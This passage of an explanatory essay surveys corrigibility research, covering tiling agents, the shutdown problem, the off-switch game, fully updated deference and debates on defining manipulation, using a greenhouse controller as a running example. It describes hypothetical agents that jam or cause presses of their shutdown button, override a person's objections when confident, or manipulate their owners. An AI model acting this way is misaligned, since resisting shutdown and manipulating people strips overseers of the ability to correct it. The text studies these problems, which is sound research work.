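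Another participant took him to mean that nobody can be certain an architecture will last forever. Benson-Tilsen said he meant the stronger claim that the upheaval would probably come fairly soon. The participant doubted that even an extremely capable mind would find it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from the ground up. Benson-Tilsen guesses that whatever determines a mind's ultimate effects would eventually become stable in some important senses, but that what we now think of as the core architecture would not.

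Someone else objected, fairly, that the argument wasn't clear enough to analyse, especially the steps from knowledge to deep change and from deep change to strong goal-pursuits. People can learn whole new sciences without losing their attachment to their children, so learning on that scale doesn't put everything in a mind at equal risk. Benson-Tilsen would need to explain which parts of a mind come under pressure and how much. His argument still gives designers a good reason to ask what would keep each safeguard in place.

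Another participant pointed out that many researchers assume people will stay in charge of how an AI updates its goals. They thought this could work, but wanted researchers to state the assumption openly. An AI that keeps learning might, for instance, conclude that what people mean by "human" includes some artificial minds.

### Agents that trust their successors

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how an agent could be confident that its successors would keep its standards. They used the term "tiling agent" for an agent that passes its properties on to its successors, because the properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor.

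Their agent takes an action only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is acceptable. It is considering building a successor that uses the same axioms and rule. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will meet situations nobody has foreseen. It therefore needs a general principle that any action the successor proves acceptable really is acceptable.

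But the controller and its successor use the same axioms, and a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 rules out this kind of self-trust. If a set of axioms can prove "if *S* can be proved from these axioms, then *S* is true", it can already prove *S*. So if the controller could prove in advance, for every dose of fertiliser, that the dose is safe if its successor proves it safe, it could already prove that every dose is safe, including a lethal one.

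A simple case shows where the trouble comes from:

1. Suppose the axioms prove "if I can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1".
2. They also prove that 0 does not equal 1.
3. Together, these imply "I cannot prove that 0 = 1", which amounts to saying that the axioms are consistent.
4. Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove their own consistency. So these axioms must be inconsistent, and inconsistent axioms can prove anything.

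*Tiling Agents*, a short introduction to the subject, calls the resulting lack of trust the Löbian obstacle. An agent can avoid it by giving its successor weaker axioms than its own, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* suggested checking only that the successor never acts without a proof and never builds anything that does. The commenter noticed that this would stop the agents from improving their basic logic. It also doesn't let the first agent conclude that a statement is true because its successor proved it.

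Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use this to prove some first results about agents that maximise expected utility. They define one agent as trusting another if the first wouldn't prefer to modify the second, given the chance.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which roughly means doing what you would have committed to before you knew what situation you would be in. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses you $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation will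 refuse. Before the flip, that agent would have wanted to rewrite itself so that it would pay. An updateless agent would pay anyway, so it has no such reason to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The simplest proof is for an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation, which would be too large for any real agent. An agent that makes its choices one at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a green or red button twice, and forgets the first press before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it is 90% sure that it presses red on the other occasion, red is worth $4.50 and green $1, so it presses red, even though it would do better if it rewrote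 itself to press green.

The theorem for this more realistic agent therefore assumes that such coordination problems don't arise and that a modification changes the agent's response to only one situation. The most demanding assumption is that the agent can judge the value of its later choice as well as if it already knew what it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

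A later note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to relax this assumption. It argues that errors in the agent's judgement carry over to the result without growing. An agent whose judgement was wrong by at most 0.1 healthy plants would never favour a self-modification by more than 0.1 plants. Full trust would require the error to shrink to zero as the agent learned, for every possible modification at once.

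A real agent also can't work out everything that follows from what it knows. Logical induction, a theory that Benson-Tilsen helped to develop, describes how such an agent can improve its beliefs by thinking longer. *Seeking Collaborators*, which describes Demski's research programme, reports a limited tiling result for agents of this kind. Combining logical induction with updateless decision theory is harder. An updateless agent does whatever it would have committed to at the start, and this could be a terrible idea because its first beliefs can be almost anything.

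Today's self-improving programs don't rely on proofs of this kind. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues discuss coding agents that edit their own code and favour versions that score well on programming tests. They found that a version's score can be a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve. The score is an even poorer guide to whether the descendants will keep that version's goals.

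Even a perfect tiling theorem would not make the goal good, because a controller that pursued the camera's count could trust its successors completely and pass the mistake on to all of them.

### The shutdown problem

To correct a bad goal, people need the AI to be corrigible, meaning disposed to accept and assist their corrections. Demski and colleagues describe this as trust in the other direction, from the AI to people. A corrigible AI is not inclined to interfere when a person tries to modify it or shut it down.

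In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues studied what looks like the simplest case, an agent that pursues its normal goal but shuts down when someone presses a button. The agent shouldn't try to prevent the press or cause it. It should also keep the button working and make sure any agents it builds will shut down too.

Suppose we give the controller one utility function for when nobody presses the button and another for when someone does. In the first case it counts healthy plants and expects 9. In the second, shutting down earns it a fixed number of points:

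| Points for shutting down after a press | What the controller has reason to do |
|---|---|
| 4 | Stop the owner from pressing the button |
| 20 | Get her to press it, for example by dyeing the leaves purple |
| 9 | Nothing, until better irrigation raises its expected 9 plants to 9.95 |

A fixed number will not keep the two cases equal as the controller learns. An idea called utility indifference replaces the fixed number with an adjustment that always makes up the difference, so a press is worth exactly what the controller would have expected without one. The controller then has no reason to influence the owner's decision.

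However, the controller also ignores what will happen if she presses the button. Suppose it must choose between two pumps. The first would give 9.5 healthy plants but flood the greenhouse if the controller shut down while the pump was running. The second would give 9 and close by itself. After the adjustment, the first pump is worth 9.5 whether or not anyone presses the button, so the controller chooses it. It also won't spend any effort on fixing a loose wire in the button, because a working button is worth no more to it than a broken one. Soares and colleagues didn't find a proposal that met all their requirements.

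In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley generalised the difficulty by proving three theorems, suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. In 2025 he proposed to avoid this by training agents to have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time. Under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how its actions affect the probability of shutdown.

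Imagine that the controller can jam the button, but doing so takes time away from the plants:

| Action | Healthy plants if it shuts down tonight | Healthy plants if it runs all month | Chance of shutdown tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 | 9 | 50% |
| Jam the button | 3 | 8 | 1% |

A classical agent calculates an expected value of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.5 for leaving the button alone and 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 8 = 7.95 for jamming it, so it jams the button. Thornley's agent compares the plans separately for each length of time. It leaves the button alone because that is better for both the shorter time (4 against 3) and the longer one (9 against 8). But it also won't sacrifice anything to repair a broken button, and developers would still have to establish that training had given the agent these unusual preferences.

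### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

Another approach makes the agent unsure of its goal. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a machine wants whatever a person wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. Suppose the controller is considering spraying a fungicide. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the spray is worth 5 points to the owner, and a 40% chance that it is worth −6 because she cares about the neighbour's bees. It has three options:

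| Option | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Spray without asking | 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 6 = 0.6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose spraying, and let her switch it off if she objects | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3 |

Letting her decide is best, because she will stop the plan only if it is bad. Since the controller is uncertain, her decision gives it useful information, so it has a reason to leave her in control of the switch even without a special rule about switches.

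This reason disappears if the controller is certain that she wants the spray, because spraying at once and asking first are then both worth 5 points. If she can also make mistakes, spraying without asking can be the better choice even when the controller is not completely certain. Suppose she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. At 60% confidence, asking is still worth 2.46 points and spraying only 0.6. Above about 92% confidence, her mistaken objections lose more points on average than her correct ones save. At 99%, spraying is worth 4.89 points and asking 4.45.

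So the controller's deference can fade as it learns what she wants. This is a problem when the controller is confident and wrong, which is the main case in which people want an off switch. This can happen because the controller can consider only the wishes its designers allowed for. If they wrongly assumed she was patient, the controller could become sure, like the observer of the impatient gardener, that she doesn't much value the plants she puts off repotting. When she tries to stop it from throwing them out, it may treat her objection as one of her mistakes. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

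Aran Nayebi's 2025 proposal gives an agent five separate utility functions instead of relying on uncertainty alone. The functions are for deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, limiting its impact and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. He proved that such an agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game and worked out how the guarantee weakens if the agent learns the five functions imperfectly.

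This makes deference more robust, but someone still has to define each of the functions. In an earlier blog discussion of off switches, a commenter asked whether an AI that must keep its switch available could mislabel the switch, as long as it still worked, or manipulate its operators into never using it. The commenter suspected that answering such questions would bring back the original problem of getting an AI to do what people want.

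### Can an agent doubt its own reasoning?

People seem to want an agent that is open to correction even when it is confident. Arbital called building one the hard problem of corrigibility. The agent would see itself as its programmers do, as an unfinished system that they may have built badly and are still trying to fix. It would check with them before taking a drastic step, even if its own calculations strongly favoured the step. It would also distrust its own calculations of what their correction would lead to.

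The controller in the off-switch game is unsure what its owner wants, but it relies on its own method of working that out. If the method gives 99% confidence, the controller acts on that figure. A controller that solved the hard problem would instead check how the figure was produced and allow for the possibility that the people who built that process might have made a mistake.

The controller's designers could add the hypothesis "my reasoning is faulty" and give it a probability, but the controller would then use the same reasoning to estimate that probability and decide what to do about it. Adding more layers of doubt would never bring in the programmers' outside view. Unlimited doubt wouldn't work either, because the controller would also have to doubt its reasons for asking the owner.

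Benson-Tilsen can dimly imagine the self-doubting agent that Arbital describes, but he can't capture it with a utility function. He finds the description compelling and relies on shared context to make sense of it. But he warns that it uses words such as "error", "correct" and "mistaken" at or beyond their limits. We understand these words through what people want, and an agent with the wrong goal might not count the same things as errors.

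He also considers defining a corrigible agent as one that treats the human as part of itself. Such an agent would accept the human's corrections as readily as its own. But people also overrule parts of themselves, as when they ignore a craving, so an agent that met this definition could still overrule the human.

### Is manipulation a coherent concept?

An AI could leave its off switch alone but talk its owner out of ever using it. A definition of corrigibility therefore has to rule out manipulation, but Byrnes (2026) thinks nobody knows how to define manipulation (*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*).

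The difficulty is that almost any conversation can change people's goals. If an AI tells the owner that a fungicide kills bees, she may stop wanting to use it. If the AI frightens her with stories about bees, she may let it run the whole greenhouse. Both conversations change what she wants, but most people would call the first good advice and the second manipulation.

Byrnes thinks people tell such cases apart by tracing a decision back to someone's free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we feel that Bob's will caused the press. We picture this will as having no causes, so the more we can explain why someone wants something, the less free they seem. A person who learns that a hormone from their empty stomach is making them want food may feel a little like the hormone's puppet.

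But all our wants have causes. Byrnes expects a highly capable AI to end up with concepts that fit the world, and to see people as systems that respond predictably to whatever happens to them. It might then have no use for the distinction between guiding a person's will and overriding it. He isn't much reassured by people who are good at influencing others, because they tend to describe what they do as inspiration or leadership. An AI that wanted to avoid manipulation might similarly decide that it was only giving helpful advice.

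Byrnes looks for a better definition and finds problems with each candidate. An AI could try to leave people's values as they would have been if it had done nothing, but telling someone a fact can change what they want. It could provide information without caring what people decide, but Byrnes wants AIs that can explain difficult and unwelcome ideas, and he doubts that an AI could do this without caring whether people understood. An AI could also follow people's own judgements about which conversations are acceptable, but it might gradually change those judgements. He worries that an AI that wanted both to maximize pleasure and to respect social norms would slowly shift the norms until they allowed what it wanted.

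Some commenters thought Byrnes was giving up too much. One pointed out that we can describe wanting without free will, as an engineer does when saying that a thermostat pushes an error towards zero. Another defined deception as spreading false beliefs that predictably lead someone to serve the deceiver's preferences instead of their own. Byrnes accepts that parts of the everyday picture have sound replacements. But this definition of deception doesn't cover an AI that changes what someone wants by telling them only carefully chosen truths.

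Another commenter argued that a natural concept of non-manipulation probably exists because capable minds need it among their own parts. To solve a large problem, a mind breaks it into smaller ones. Suppose you want to look nice tonight and need to dry your sweater. If the part of your mind working on the sweater took over all your attention, you might forget to get dressed. A mind whose parts constantly did this to each other would achieve little, so a powerful one must have some way of preventing it.

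Byrnes replied that people don't have such separate parts and usually keep the larger aim in the back of their minds. The commenter answered that people often do lose sight of it. The argument gives some reason to expect a solution, but no description of one. It also may not apply to an AI and its owner, because they may not share an aim the way the parts of a mind do.

A more concrete suggestion is to judge the process that changes a person's mind. Most people know that trying heroin would make them want more of it, but they don't want to try it because they don't regard that as a legitimate way for their wishes to change. One commenter proposed training a fast AI to predict the results of a slower process of deliberation that people trust, but expected the question of what makes a process legitimate to be as complicated as human values.

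### Is corrigibility the easier target?

Many people who favour corrigibility accept that it has no exact definition, but still think it requires less of the specifier than a complete account of human values does. The greenhouse owner wouldn't have to decide in advance how much a frosted plant is worth, as long as the controller asked her and accepted her answer.

One of Byrnes's commenters makes a similar case about manipulation, and thinks people can supply the judgement needed to decide what counts as it. The owner could tell her AI not to do anything she would consider manipulating her, and to report any borderline cases. If the AI really wanted to follow instructions, it would use all its intelligence to notice manipulation. The commenter concedes that this might not produce the best possible future, but expects one that people would like a lot.

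Someone objected with the example of an AI that also wants a world full of pink ponies. It might find a series of conversations that led its owner to want ponies without her thinking it had manipulated her. Before the conversations, she would have considered this severe manipulation. The first commenter replied that if an honest AI could persuade her, she must really like ponies. They disagree about whether her standards before or after the conversations should count, and telling the AI to follow "her standards" doesn't settle this.

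Paul Christiano argued in 2017 that a roughly corrigible AI can also become more corrigible over time. It still tries to help its operators find and fix its faults, so each correction should make the next one easier. If each round removed half of the remaining faults, about 3% would be left after five rounds. But this works only for faults that the AI helps people find. If it wrongly believed its reports were complete, many rounds could pass without anyone noticing.

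An agent with a detailed set of human values could lose them as it learns, just as a corrigible agent could lose its corrigibility, so the risk of drift is not an objection to corrigibility in particular. A corrigible agent might at least give people a chance to notice the drift, provided that it was still corrigible when they did.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are much less hopeful, partly because their own attempts to describe a corrigible agent kept failing. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an early draft of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book said that this work was the real reason they were particularly confident that the problem is hard. The post accepts that people should be wary of such confidence about something that has never happened. One commenter on the post complained that pessimists treat every AI that is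 hard to steer as confirmation, but don't change their minds when the cause turns out to be something else that is easy to fix.

The failed formulas show that it is hard to add corrigibility to an agent that otherwise maximises a utility function. They are weaker evidence about systems that learn to follow instructions and may not have a utility function. But as an AI becomes more capable, it may pursue its goals more consistently and so behave more like the agents in the theorems.

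One commenter who welcomed Byrnes's post doesn't expect corrigibility to work for vastly superintelligent agents, and thinks people will have to give AIs good values before such agents exist. On this view, corrigible AIs would be useful only while people can still recognise their mistakes.
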